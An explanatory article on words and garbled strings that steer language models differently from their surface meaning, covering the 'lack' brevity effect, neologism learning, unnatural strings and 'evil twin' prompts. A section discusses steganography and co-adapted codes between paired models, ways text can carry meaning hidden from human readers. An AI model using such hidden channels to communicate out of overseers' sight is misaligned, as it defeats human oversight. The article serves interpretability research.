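# Words and phrases that mean something different to language models than to people

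## What does it mean for a model to read a phrase differently from a person?

English speakers don't use "lack" to ask for brevity, but Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* that the word makes answers from Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, much shorter on average. When "Give me a lack answer" is added to a request for a tiramisu recipe, most of the model's answer is "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

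A language model is a program that takes in some text and gives a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots write their answers by drawing from those probabilities, one piece at a time. Since the probabilities come from training on enormous amounts of human writing, a model's responses to most words are roughly what a person would expect. But some words and strings affect the model consistently, in prompt after prompt, in ways that their *surface sense* (what a competent human reader takes them to mean) doesn't explain. This matters to people who write prompts, and probably more to people who rely on English descriptions of a model's inner workings. They could misunderstand a description by reading it in its surface sense, even though nobody meant to hide anything.

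### From text to numbers

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into *tokens* before the model processes it, so the model never works on letters directly. Tokens are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list. The model looks up each token's *embedding*, a long list of numbers, in a table. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the lists from the layer below to compute a new list for every position, mixing in information from earlier positions. Researchers call the list at one layer and one position an *activation*. The model converts the top layer's list at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

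Training adjusts the embeddings, along with everything else in the model, to give a little more probability to the token that actually came next in a piece of text. Tokens that appear in similar contexts receive similar adjustments and tend to end up with similar effects. Linguists had a version of this idea long before language models. Their distributional hypothesis holds that the contexts in which a word occurs determine its meaning, or at least reveal much of it. J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps" (quoted in Trott, 2024, *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*).

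Someone who overhears scraps of talk about holiday plans can guess that the holiday is in summer because the words they caught occur near "summer" far more often than near "winter" (Connell and Lynott, 2024, *What can language models tell us about human cognition*). So people, like models, learn from the contexts in which words appear. But people also learn from experience, such as tasting coffee, and from parents who correct them when they misuse a word. A model trained on text alone has only the contexts, though it has far more of them than any reader will see. If, hypothetically, "lack" occurred unusually often beside clipped, minimal text, training would lead the model to associate the word with that kind of text, whatever its dictionary definition.

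A word may not have one settled meaning inside a model. The LessWrong post *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories* quotes researchers who doubt that any word has a meaning apart from its context, because models like GPT-3 compute each word's vector as a weighted average over the surrounding text. But Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that when models inferred concepts from definitions, the resulting representations converged towards a shared structure that did not depend on context and that predicted human judgements well. Whoever is right, establishing what a word means to a model requires trying it in many prompts.

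### A working definition

That suggests a testable definition. A string $s$ means $t$ to a model if replacing $t$ with $s$ across many prompts barely changes the model's distribution of responses. The definition refers to a distribution because a model assigns a probability to every possible response, and two runs on the same prompt can differ.

A standard measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, use to compare whole prompts. Write $c[t]$ for a prompt that contains $t$, $c[s]$ for the same prompt with $s$ swapped in, and $P(y \mid c[t])$ for the probability that the model answers the first prompt with $y$. Then

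$$D(t \to s) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid c[t])}\big[\log P(y \mid c[t]) - \log P(y \mid c[s])\big]$$

To estimate $D$, we sample an answer from the model to a prompt containing $t$. We take the log probability of that answer and subtract the log probability of the same answer when $s$ replaces $t$ in the prompt. Averaging this difference over many answers estimates the KL divergence for that prompt, and we average again over many prompts to get a value for the string across prompts. $D$ is zero only if the swap leaves the probabilities of the model's answers unchanged in every prompt, and it grows as $s$ makes the usual answers to $t$ less likely.

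An example from Melamed and colleagues gives a sense of what counts as a small divergence between two prompts. They showed GPT-4 a hundred responses to "Describe the star formation process." and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which most people would accept as nearly the same request. Its divergence from the original, measured on an open model called Vicuna, was 16.3. With natural logarithms, that makes a typical answer to the original about 12 million times less probable under the paraphrase. The figure is that large because it covers a whole answer. Spread over 100 tokens, it makes each token about 15% less probable on average. A garbled string found by a search algorithm scored 4.4, so it was a better substitute for the original prompt even though nobody could read it.

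The measure is therefore stricter than a person's sense of "same meaning", and its scores need comparisons to be interpretable. A sensible test would compare the score of $s$ with the score of an ordinary paraphrase and with the score for deleting $t$ altogether. The deletion score helps show whether $t$ had much effect to begin with. Melamed and colleagues cite earlier work by Webson and Pavlick in which irrelevant text could often replace the instructions in a prompt without reducing performance, because the prompt also contained worked examples. Under a naive reading of the definition, the irrelevant text would "mean" the same as the instructions, but more likely the instructions had little effect.

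The divergence also depends on its direction. If $s$ produces exactly the answers that $t$ would produce half of the time, and nonsense the other half, $D(t \to s)$ is only $\log 2$, or about 0.69, because every answer typical of $t$ keeps half its probability. The divergence from $s$ to $t$ would be huge, since $t$ almost never produces the nonsense, so a careful test computes both. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, avoid the problem with a symmetric measure. They draw continuations from both strings, score each continuation under both, and average the absolute difference in log-probability per token. They report that 10 to 20 continuations per string are enough to approximate the distance, and that the distances largely agree with human ratings of sentence similarity. They also apply the idea to single words, treating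 a word's meaning as the likelihood of finding it between any given left and right context.

All of this concerns effects, and two strings can have the same effect without the model understanding them in the same way. They could lead to the same answers by different routes through the layers, and the difference might show up in a prompt outside the test. Liu and colleagues similarly note that a model's answer that two sentences are similar doesn't show that it represents them in the same way internally. They also raise a more basic objection from Bender and Koller. If meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, then a model trained on text alone can't learn it, and no string means anything to such a model. Someone who holds that view can take "means" here as shorthand for "can replace", which doesn't change the experimental results.

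In practice, there may be no good $t$. "Lack" behaves somewhat like a request for a short answer, but *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the same research, reports that asking Gemma outright for a single sentence does not produce the same terse tone, so "single-sentence" is only an approximate translation. The match also holds in a particular frame ("Give me a ___ answer"), and nobody has shown that it holds in ordinary sentences about a lack of money. Outsiders often can't see a closed model's probabilities, so researchers usually use a weaker test than the definition and check whether one measurable property of the answers, such as their length, changes.

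### Where a mismatch can come from

Suppose a string passes the test but its surface meaning is far from $t$. This could have happened in at least three ways, which call for different responses.

The model may have a *preexisting association*, a link between the string and a meaning or behaviour that existed before anyone trained the model to communicate or conceal anything. "Lack" seems to have such a link to shorter responses. Hewitt and colleagues found the word by training the embedding of a single invented token and asking the model for synonyms. They kept every other parameter frozen, and "lack" shortens responses even in prompts without the invented token, so the link existed before their experiment.

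Or two models may have developed a *co-adapted code*, a way of using words that they learned by training together and that outsiders don't share. This could easily arise when one model turns an activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built such pairs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and note that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or to have any semantic relation to the activation. This is a practical concern, since *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a pair that rebuilt activations well from text whose claims were almost all implausible.

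The remaining possibility is deliberate concealment, in which a sender chooses words so that an informed receiver gets a message and everyone else misses it. Carrying information in a text beyond its overt meaning is called *steganography*, and people have practised the deliberate kind for centuries. Project CETI's *When Text Hides Text* (2026) presents a recent paper by Antonio Norelli and Michael Bronstein that applies language models to this practice.

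Concealment requires a sender with something to hide. A co-adapted code can develop without that motive, but it requires a partner and a reward for conveying information. A preexisting association requires none of these, because it can form during ordinary training, which rewards a model for predicting text. Any regularity that helps prediction can leave a trace in the model's embeddings and layers, even one that no human reader has noticed or would call meaning. The association has no effect until a prompt happens to contain the word. An odd association is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model is hiding anything.

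In principle, one can tell the cases apart. A preexisting association shows up in a frozen model with no partner, and may show up in other models that learned from similar text. A co-adapted code should fail when an outside model reads the text. Concealment should depend on having a secret, and change when the secret does. In practice, the cases can mix. A pair of models under pressure to pack information into few words might well use associations that one of them already had, since that model wouldn't need to learn them.

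### How far people and models agree on ordinary words

These differences are surprising because models don't read all words strangely. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* (Hagihara and Miyazawa, 2026), a University of Osaka study in *Behavior Research Methods*, gives an idea of how closely their readings match people's. The study had four models rate 695 English words that children learn early, then compared the ratings with those that human adults had given in earlier studies. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the 405-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

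The models rated words on 21 dimensions, including concreteness, imageability (how easily a word calls up a mental image), pleasantness, arousal (how intense an emotion the word provokes) and iconicity (how much a word sounds like what it means, as "zigzag" does). Other dimensions measure how easily a body can interact with what the word refers to, how social the word is, how strongly people associate it with babies, and how much it involves each of six senses and five parts of the body. The instructions followed the original human studies as closely as possible. Each model rated the full list ten times per dimension, in a new random order each time, and the researchers averaged the results.

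Hagihara and Miyazawa measured agreement mainly with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if people and model put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. All four models scored above .82 for concreteness, imageability and bodily interaction, but the reported correlations for iconicity and arousal were below .48. They suggest that agreement on iconicity was low because the human raters said each word aloud before judging it, which a text model can't do.

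A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still differ in scale. GPT-4o-mini ordered the words by adult bodily interaction much as people do (.83), but its ratings had a visibly different spread. The study detected such differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average. The models also disagreed with one another, even when they came from the same company. People's arousal ratings have almost no correlation with the age at which children learn a word (−.03), but the correlation was −.25 for GPT-4o's ratings and +.25 for GPT-4o-mini's.

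All four models' ratings matched people's least closely for function words, such as prepositions and conjunctions. People find "in" and "more" more concrete than "of" or "because", while the models gave all function words uniformly low ratings. In the University of Osaka's *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?* (2026), a summary for the public, Miyazawa takes this as a sign that models do not perceive such words the way people do. That may be right, but part of the gap could be statistical, because when a model gives nearly every word the same score, there is little variation to correlate with people's ratings.

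A larger comparison of people and models, covering about 4,442 concepts, suggests that models do worse on the parts of a word's meaning that involve the body (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*). The Osaka data fit this only partly. The models did poorly on how much a word involves the mouth, head, torso or legs, but very well on how easily a body can interact with a thing.

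Models and people therefore largely agree on common words, with gaps in particular places. An association like the one between "lack" and brevity is an exception and needs its own evidence. The Osaka study could not have found such an association, because its models only rated words, one property at a time. A model might give "lack" ordinary ratings and still cut its answer short when the word appears in a request. The four models also date from 2024, so the exact correlations may not hold for current systems.

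## Can an ordinary English word have a second meaning that only models share?

Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind came across "lack" by accident. They had taught Gemma a new word that made it answer in a single sentence, and they wanted to know whether the model could also work with it as a word, for instance by naming synonyms, or whether the word only triggered short answers. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, they were hoping for something like "short" or "concise". When Gemma offered "lack", they thought it was a negative result until they tried it in a prompt.

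How much this tells us depends partly on how they made the new word, because its history could have influenced which synonyms came up.

### Teaching a frozen model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues call their method *neologism learning*. It trains only the new word's embedding, so the word can affect the model only through connections the model already has.

The training questions came from LIMA, a public collection of varied requests to a chatbot. The team added a sentence to each question, such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new token. The model receives this token as a list of numbers, not as the text "~short". Each question came with two answers. A strong language model wrote the *chosen* answer under a plain English instruction, such as "Be as concise as possible." The *rejected* answer showed Gemma's default behaviour. The team gave Gemma no definition,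 so it could learn the word's meaning only from the answers.

Training then adjusts the new embedding to make the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less so. Write $g(y)$ for how much the log probability of an answer $y$ has risen since training began, $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The loss that training tries to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_c) - g(y_r)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_c)\big)$$

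where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. The first term shrinks when the chosen answer gains more than the rejected one. By itself, that would let training make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one fell faster. The second term discourages this by rewarding a gain for the chosen answer. A simpler loss, which only raised the probability of the chosen answers, worked less well on average, though "lack" came out of an early experiment that used it.

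The team taught Gemma seven simple concepts this way, using 700 questions with three sampled answers each, and tested the new words on 100 other questions. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training answers:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{training score} - \text{usual score}}$$

The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. Six of the seven closed at least 95%, but the word for long answers closed only 36%. The method also worked on odder concepts, such as mentioning islands. A model following that concept might respond to a question about getting promoted by sympathising with someone cut off from the "promotion mainland".

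A real word should still work when the phrasing changes. On a subset of five concepts, the new words closed 101% of the gap in the sentence used for training, 75% in other phrasings, and 52% when a prompt combined two of them. Training on a wider range of phrasings, including negated ones, raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%. The original versions therefore depended partly on the exact sentence around them. The team tested "lack" and the other synonyms only in that sentence, so those results may not hold in other phrasings.

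### How "lack" turned up

Hewitt and colleagues use *self-verbalization* for a model's own description, in ordinary language, of what a new word means. The model could easily make this description up, so they check it with *plug-in evaluation*. They replace the new word in the prompt with the description and measure whether the model behaves the same way.

In the transcript behind "lack", Gemma was asked for ten synonyms of the new word. It made up an Ancient Greek origin for the word, with the meaning "not" or "without", and gave a pronunciation. It then listed words that fit that meaning: no, lack, absence, negation, denial, the prefix "un-", without, not, zero and void.

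With "Give me a lack answer" added to the test questions, Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences on average to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so the formula gives

$$\frac{42.9 - 15.8}{42.9 - 1.2} = \frac{27.1}{41.7} \approx 65\%$$

The team then tried the request on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that had never seen the new token, and the median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. A median and a mean aren't directly comparable, so we can't conclude that "lack" works better on Gemini. But such a large drop makes it unlikely that the effect is a quirk of one small model.

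This led to the term *machine-only synonym*, for a word that looks odd or unrelated to people but makes a model behave as the new word does. Spelling doesn't seem to explain the effect. Hewitt and colleagues say that "lack" shares no tokens with any synonym for brevity that they know of, such as "laconic".

### What the other synonyms did

The team systematically asked Gemma for synonyms of all seven new words and plugged them in one at a time. The table below gives some of the results, along with the existing word whose embedding was the starting point for training.

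| Concept | Starting word | New word | Some of Gemma's synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | detailed −6%, lengthy 13%, voluminous 24% |
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | exact 36%, accurate 27%, identical 58% |
| Single sentence | accurate | 98% | statement 86%, text 60%, record 0% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | solitary 2%, lone 1%, single 5% |
| Flattery | single | 103% | unrivaled 25%, unparalleled 33%, uncomplicated −1% |
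| Refusal | single | 95% | nonfunctional 44%, ineffective 23%, unit 1% |
| Wrong answers | single | 103% | small 14%, tiny 24% |

On average, the most common synonym for each concept closed 25% of the gap, and the best one closed 39%. Without the concept of single-sentence answers, for which "statement" closed 86% of the gap, these averages drop to about 15% and 31%. A person asked for "a statement answer" might well reply with one sentence, so "statement" is hardly a machine-only synonym.

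Even an ordinary synonym can fail the plug-in test. When the team wanted long answers, "detailed" meant roughly the right thing, yet asking for a detailed answer made Gemma's answers slightly shorter, at 733 words against the usual 778. Some of this difference may be noise, as the paper gives two averages for Gemma's usual answers, 778 and 787 words. Those answers were also already long, which probably left less room for any word to lengthen them.

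"Unrivaled" is a better candidate for a hidden sense. Asking Gemma for "an unrivaled answer" raised its flattery score from 1.6 to 3.3 on a 10-point scale, where 1 was the lowest score and another model did the scoring. The rise is modest, and people also associate superlatives with praise, so a human writer might flatter more in response to this request too.

Many of the synonyms also resemble the starting words. The words that began as "accurate" produced "exact", "precise" and "identical", while those that began as "single" produced "solitary", "lone", "unique" and "unrivaled". In one reply about the single-sentence word, Gemma gave an example of an "accurate" answer. Training apparently changed the embeddings enough to alter behaviour but left much of the old meaning in place, and some of that meaning appeared in the synonyms.

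This could explain why Gemma proposed "unrivaled", but not why "unrivaled" makes answers more flattering, because the plug-in prompt doesn't contain the new token and nobody had changed the embedding of "unrivaled". If anything, the resemblance makes the steering harder to interpret. If the synonyms mostly come from an unrelated starting word, they are close to an arbitrary selection with respect to flattery or wrongness. And if such a selection still closes 14% or 24% of the gap, many other words might do the same.

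### How odd is "lack", really?

One could test this by putting random words into "Give me a ___ answer" and seeing how often the answers shrink as much as they do with "lack". The paper doesn't include this test, though a few of its results serve as accidental controls. "Record" left the average practically unchanged at 42.8 sentences, so the sentence pattern alone doesn't shorten answers. But "accurate" closed 27% of the gap for short answers and "corresponding" closed 31%, and neither word has much to do with length.

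"Lack" scored 65%, higher than "accurate" and "corresponding", though the figures for those two come from counting words and the figure for "lack" comes from counting sentences. It falls between "text" (60%) and "assertion" (71%). The sentence pattern alone probably doesn't explain an effect this large. But we don't know how many other English nouns would do as well, and the "lack" result would be much less interesting if it were one in ten rather than one in a thousand.

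The team also singled out "lack" from a list of ten words about absence, and the paper gives no scores for the other nine. If "void" and "absence" also shorten answers, the association belongs to a whole family of words and seems more like something a person could understand. A lack is a deficiency, and an answer with most of its contents missing is short, so someone who received the ungrammatical request for "a lack answer" might guess that it meant a short one. This doesn't fully explain the association, because a deficient answer could just as well be false or unhelpful, whereas Gemma's tiramisu recipe is recognisably a recipe. Still, calling the meaning "machine-only" requires evidence from people. Hewitt and colleagues rely on their own sense of English, and nobody seems to have given human writers the same prompts.

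The evidence covers two models from the same company. They may have been trained on similar data or in similar ways, so testing "lack" on other developers' models would help show whether models in general share the association.

The synonyms may also be unstable. When the team later retrained a word for single-sentence answers with a different loss, Gemma gave synonyms such as "statement", "declaration" and "record", but not "lack". The wording of the request had also changed, so we can't tell whether the new loss or the new wording caused the difference. Either way, a list of synonyms shouldn't be treated as the single meaning the new word has for the model.

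"Lack" seems to have an effect that most people wouldn't expect from its usual English use. This is good evidence for an association but rather weak evidence for a second meaning.

### Longer descriptions

A single word can't convey much, so the team also had Gemma describe its new words at length through a questionnaire of twelve prompts. These asked for synonyms, a description of the answers, the tone Gemma would take and an instruction that would produce the same behaviour. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies into a single instruction, which the team used in place of the new word. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, nearly as much as the new words themselves.

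The figure is weaker evidence than it looks that Gemma can explain what it has learned, because Gemini read everything Gemma wrote, including passages that displayed the behaviour without describing it. Gemma's explanations may be right for some concepts. Asked about the word for wrong answers, it replied that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". But when asked about the word that made it overuse "like", Gemma described a single, focused thought, which fits the starting word "single" much better than the training data. Its replies were also full of "like, really, really", and Gemini's instruction mentioned fillers such as "like". Hewitt and colleagues themselves suspect that Gemini based this on the style of the replies.

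The wrong-answer instruction has a separate problem. It closed 127% of the gap, which means it scored higher than the training answers. But the instruction was for Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters, while the training answers came from a request for something factually wrong or fatally flawed. Gibberish is incorrect, so it scores well, but a confident falsehood is different and more dangerous. The plug-in test measured only wrongness, so it couldn't distinguish the two.

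### A test on another model

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), Park, Ramamurthi and Terry repeated the method on Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model. They taught it "~short", for answers under 50 words, and "~kidmode", for answers that a schoolchild could follow. The embeddings for both new words started from the embedding of "general".

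The main question was whether a new word can replace fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. The comparison was with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small matrices added to the model's layers. LoRA trained about 3.4 million numbers, while the new word required training only 4,096. "~Short" cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, closing 95.5% of the gap. With LoRA, the average rose to 346 words, but only because the model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit, and the median was 75.5. On "~kidmode", the new word closed 69% of the gap and LoRA closed 60%.

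Park and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't look for the best way to fine-tune, so the comparison is weak evidence about LoRA in general. The setups also differed, since "~kidmode" got ten passes through the data and LoRA got five. Plain English may be a more informative comparison. The instruction that had produced the short training answers closed 94.8% of the gap when given directly to Mistral, about as much as "~short" did. The instruction for child-friendly answers closed 86%, clearly more than "~kidmode" did.

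So the method works outside Google's models, but it produced no machine-only synonyms in Mistral. The synonyms for "~short" included "brief", "succinct" and "fleeting", and those for "~kidmode" included "childlike" and "uncomplicated", all of which a person could have suggested. The starting word again affected the results, as Mistral's output twice described the synonyms for "~short" as similar in meaning to "Average". Mistral also produced two words that don't exist, "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". Park and colleagues guess that these were attempts to write "~kidmode" that failed because the model had never seen the token in an answer.

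None of this refutes the "lack" result. Park and colleagues didn't test "lack" on Mistral, and they prepared descriptions for plug-in evaluation but reported no scores for them. Two concepts and one model are also a small sample for finding something that may be rare.

### Do people need new words for what models know?

The experiments grew out of an earlier argument in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. The paper's best examples come from games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that surprised expert players, and the general idea behind it is still unclear. Researchers have also extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, which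 suggests that people can learn concepts that are alien to them.

If that's right, they argue, we should coin words for machine concepts, much as English speakers coined "doomscrolling". One reason is convenience. A speaker without the word "house" could describe a house each time, but would struggle to build "houseboat" or "courthouse" out of the description. The more important reason here is that when we use a familiar word for a model's concept, we tend to assume the concept is the same as ours. When OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". A made-up name would have reminded everyone that what the unit tracked probably differed from what people mean by "sentiment", in ways nobody had yet worked out.

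Hewitt and colleagues argue in their position paper that existing words aren't enough, because although a long description may exist for any concept, it would be too cumbersome to use. They also expect the gap to widen rather than close as models improve, at least once machines outperform people, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such machines can do.

The later experiments don't do much to settle this. All seven simple concepts began as English instructions, so it isn't surprising that English descriptions worked nearly as well as the new tokens. A harder case was a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to its own standard answer. That concept is easy to define with access to Gemini's probabilities but hard to put into an instruction. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when given five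 examples instead. A new word might be needed for this kind of concept, but the paper doesn't report how Gemma described it.

"Lack" supports the warning about familiar words more than it supports the call for new ones. A reader who saw "lack" in a description of a model's internal state might not connect it with brevity. A new token wouldn't mislead anyone in this way, but it would eventually have to be explained in English.

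### Prompts that worked whatever they said

Well before "lack", researchers had noticed that what a prompt does can be only loosely connected to what it means. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave models pairs of sentences and tested whether they could tell if the second followed from the first. Some prompts asked this properly, while others put an irrelevant remark between the two sentences, such as a warning against boiling bonito flakes for too long. With a handful of training examples, models learned about equally fast from both kinds of prompt. The pattern held for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

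The examples in such prompts probably affect the answers more than the instructions do, whereas the single word "lack" changes the answers a great deal. The instructions still had some effect, since each model did worse with at least one kind of misleading instruction. Training on instructions also helped. T0++, which had the most of this training, was the only model that distinguished proper prompts from every type of bad one without seeing any examples. Even so, it scored 78% when asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper questions. If it had answered the grammar question, it would have scored about 53%. Chatbots now get far more training on instructions than T0++ did, so these results may not apply well to them.

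A more famous case involves *Star Trek*. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) added encouragement such as "This will be fun!" to school maths problems. This helped Mistral-7B when it reasoned step by step, but Llama2-70B did best with no added message when it answered without such reasoning. Battle and Gollapudi then let each model write and select its own prompts. For one set of 50 problems, the prompt Llama2-70B selected asked it to plot a course through turbulence and began its answer with "Captain's Log, Stardate". They concluded that an affinity for *Star Trek* can improve a model's mathematical reasoning.

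The paper's figures give little support for this. With the prompt, the model scored 66% on the problems used to select it, but only 52% on 50 others, compared with 60% on those same 50 without any such message. That difference is only four problems, too few to show that the prompt did harm either. When the optimiser had 100 problems, it chose a completely different story, in which the life of a president's adviser depended on the answer. With that prompt, the model scored 60% on new problems, compared with 63% without any message.

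## Can strings that look like gibberish carry a definite meaning?

A prompt about *Star Trek* is at least readable. Search algorithms can also find *unnatural strings*, which look like noise to people but which models handle much like meaningful sentences. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, made such strings out of plain sentences. One of the sentences was "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", and its garbled version begins:

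> EcoGardenslaz proceeded thus,- sust "able deix um nouvelles packstoff launchedierteutabetLng initiative.

The rest of the string is code-like symbols and scraps of several languages. A patient reader can pick out the company's name, "launched", "initiative" and the two halves of "sustainable". "Nouvelles" is French for "new", and "packstoff" looks like German for packaging material. Models may also interpret the string by picking out familiar pieces. A more exciting possibility is that the apparent noise has meanings for models that it doesn't have for people.

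### Searching for a string that translates back

Duan and colleagues score a candidate string by how likely models are to turn it back into the original sentence. If $S$ is the plain sentence and $x$ a candidate, the search looks for

$$S' = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

where $M$ runs over the models that do the scoring and $t$ over instructions such as a request to translate the string into natural language. Two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, did the scoring.

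There are too many possible strings to try them all, so the search improves one string step by step. It starts with the words of the original sentence in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them. For each position, it computes a gradient, which estimates how much each replacement token would raise the score. It then builds a batch of candidates from the most promising replacements, changing one token in each, and keeps the candidate with the best combined score from both models. The search repeats these steps many times to produce the final string.

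Every word of the original is present at the start and can survive to the end. The scoring rewards translation, so some of the added tokens may be there because they prompt a model to translate. The EcoGardens string contains "Parse" and "grammar level", which could plausibly have this effect, though the paper doesn't test it.

### How well models read the strings

When Duan and colleagues asked models to translate the finished strings, the models reproduced the original exactly for 56% of short invented facts and 66% of maths problems. But the search had selected the strings for this task, so a different task is a fairer test.

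The researchers prepared two sets of 100 short texts. The first contained facts about made-up companies and people, which no model could know from training. The second contained easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. They garbled each text, left the question about it in plain English, and counted the models' correct answers. For comparison, they also tested the models on the search's starting point, which was the original words in shuffled order with special characters mixed in.

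| Texts and models | Plain text | Shuffled words | Unnatural string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, the two scoring models | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts, five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Maths problems, the two scoring models | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Maths problems, five other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The five other models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Llama 3. The search didn't use any of them, so the strings don't depend on the quirks of Mistral and Vicuna.

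The results for invented facts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model could answer at least one of the questions by copying. It asks which company launched the packaging initiative, and the string opens with the company's name. The maths problems are harder to answer this way. In one, Carly collects seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms, so a model must work out which number belongs to what. The other models solved twice as many of these problems from the unnatural strings as from the shuffled words, even though the shuffled version contained every original word, so the search must have added something useful. It may have put the words in a better order or added tokens that help show how they relate, but the paper doesn't separate these possibilities.

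Part of the advantage seems to come from the format of the prompt. In a second version of the test, the garbled text came first, the model's reply was "OK, got it", and the question followed in a separate message. The gap on maths problems shrank from 27 percentage points to 18. So some of the failures with shuffled words may be due more to how models react to a messy prompt than to what they can extract from it.

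Duan and colleagues also tried keeping only the most influential tokens of each problem. With 70% of the tokens left, the larger Llama 3 model solved 24% of the maths problems, compared with 75% from the unnatural strings. Judging by the published example, this comparison is close to worthless, because the shortened version of Carly's problem leaves out the number 14, which is needed to find the answer.

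Base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained as chatbots, can also read some of these strings. After eight worked examples in ordinary English, the base version of Mistral solved 38% of the garbled maths problems and 71% of the plain ones. The base version of the smaller Llama 3 solved 42% and 87%. So the ability doesn't come from chatbot training, which fits the idea of a preexisting association.

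### Training on unnatural instructions

If the strings carry meaning, a model should be able to learn from them. Duan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers from the LIMA dataset. They first had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, because the search couldn't handle long ones. They then garbled the instructions, left the answers in plain English, and fine-tuned three base models on the result.

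A judge model compared answers from models fine-tuned on garbled instructions with answers from the same models fine-tuned on plain instructions. A win rate of 50% would mean the two did equally well. The models trained on garbled instructions won 49.8% of comparisons for the smaller Llama 3, 47.1% for Gemma 2 and 52.2% for the larger Llama 3.

The controls, in which the instructions were random tokens or missing, weaken this evidence. On MixEval, a test that combines questions from many datasets, the smaller Llama 3 scored 55.7% after training on plain instructions, 54.7% after training on unnatural ones, and 51.6% after training on answers with no instructions. Most of what this model learned from fine-tuning evidently came from the answers. The larger Llama 3's results better support the claim that the strings contribute something. It scored 76.0% with plain instructions, 74.8% with unnatural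 ones, and 63.1% with none.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on garbled maths problems and tested them on garbled problems they hadn't seen. These models solved 31.8% on average, compared with 20.6% for models fine-tuned on the plain versions. The garbled strings must therefore share some patterns that models don't fully use without this training, so the associations a model already has don't entirely explain what it can get out of an unnatural string.

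### Strings with the same effect as a prompt

Melamed and colleagues look for strings that have the same effect on a model as a given prompt. This is closer to the definition of meaning as replaceability than testing whether a model can translate a string. They sample answers to the original prompt and search for the string that makes those answers most probable. Since the answers' probabilities under the original prompt are fixed, this also minimises the estimated KL divergence from the prompt to the string. The search again uses gradients to help swap tokens one at a time. They call the resulting strings *evil twins* because the strings behave like the original prompt but look garbled.

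The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil." is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4's guess at the prompt, based on the answers to it, was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4. The gibberish does better, as it did with the star-formation prompt. The twin keeps "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two", which makes the result less surprising. GPT-4's fluent version dropped the request for two ways and added a garden, so in some respects the twin is the more accurate paraphrase.

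Starting the search from readable text also helps a lot. Searches that began with GPT-4's guess at the original prompt ended up closer to that prompt than the guess itself in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for searches that began with arbitrary tokens.

The twins worked on other models too. Melamed and colleagues took 100 twins they had found with Vicuna, gave them to a range of models and had GPT-4 rate how well the answers fitted the original prompts. Gemini Pro's answers got the top rating in 75% of cases, GPT-4's in 62% and Claude 3 Haiku's in 36%. The paper doesn't give ratings for answers to the plain prompts, so we can't tell how many of the lower ratings are due to the garbling.

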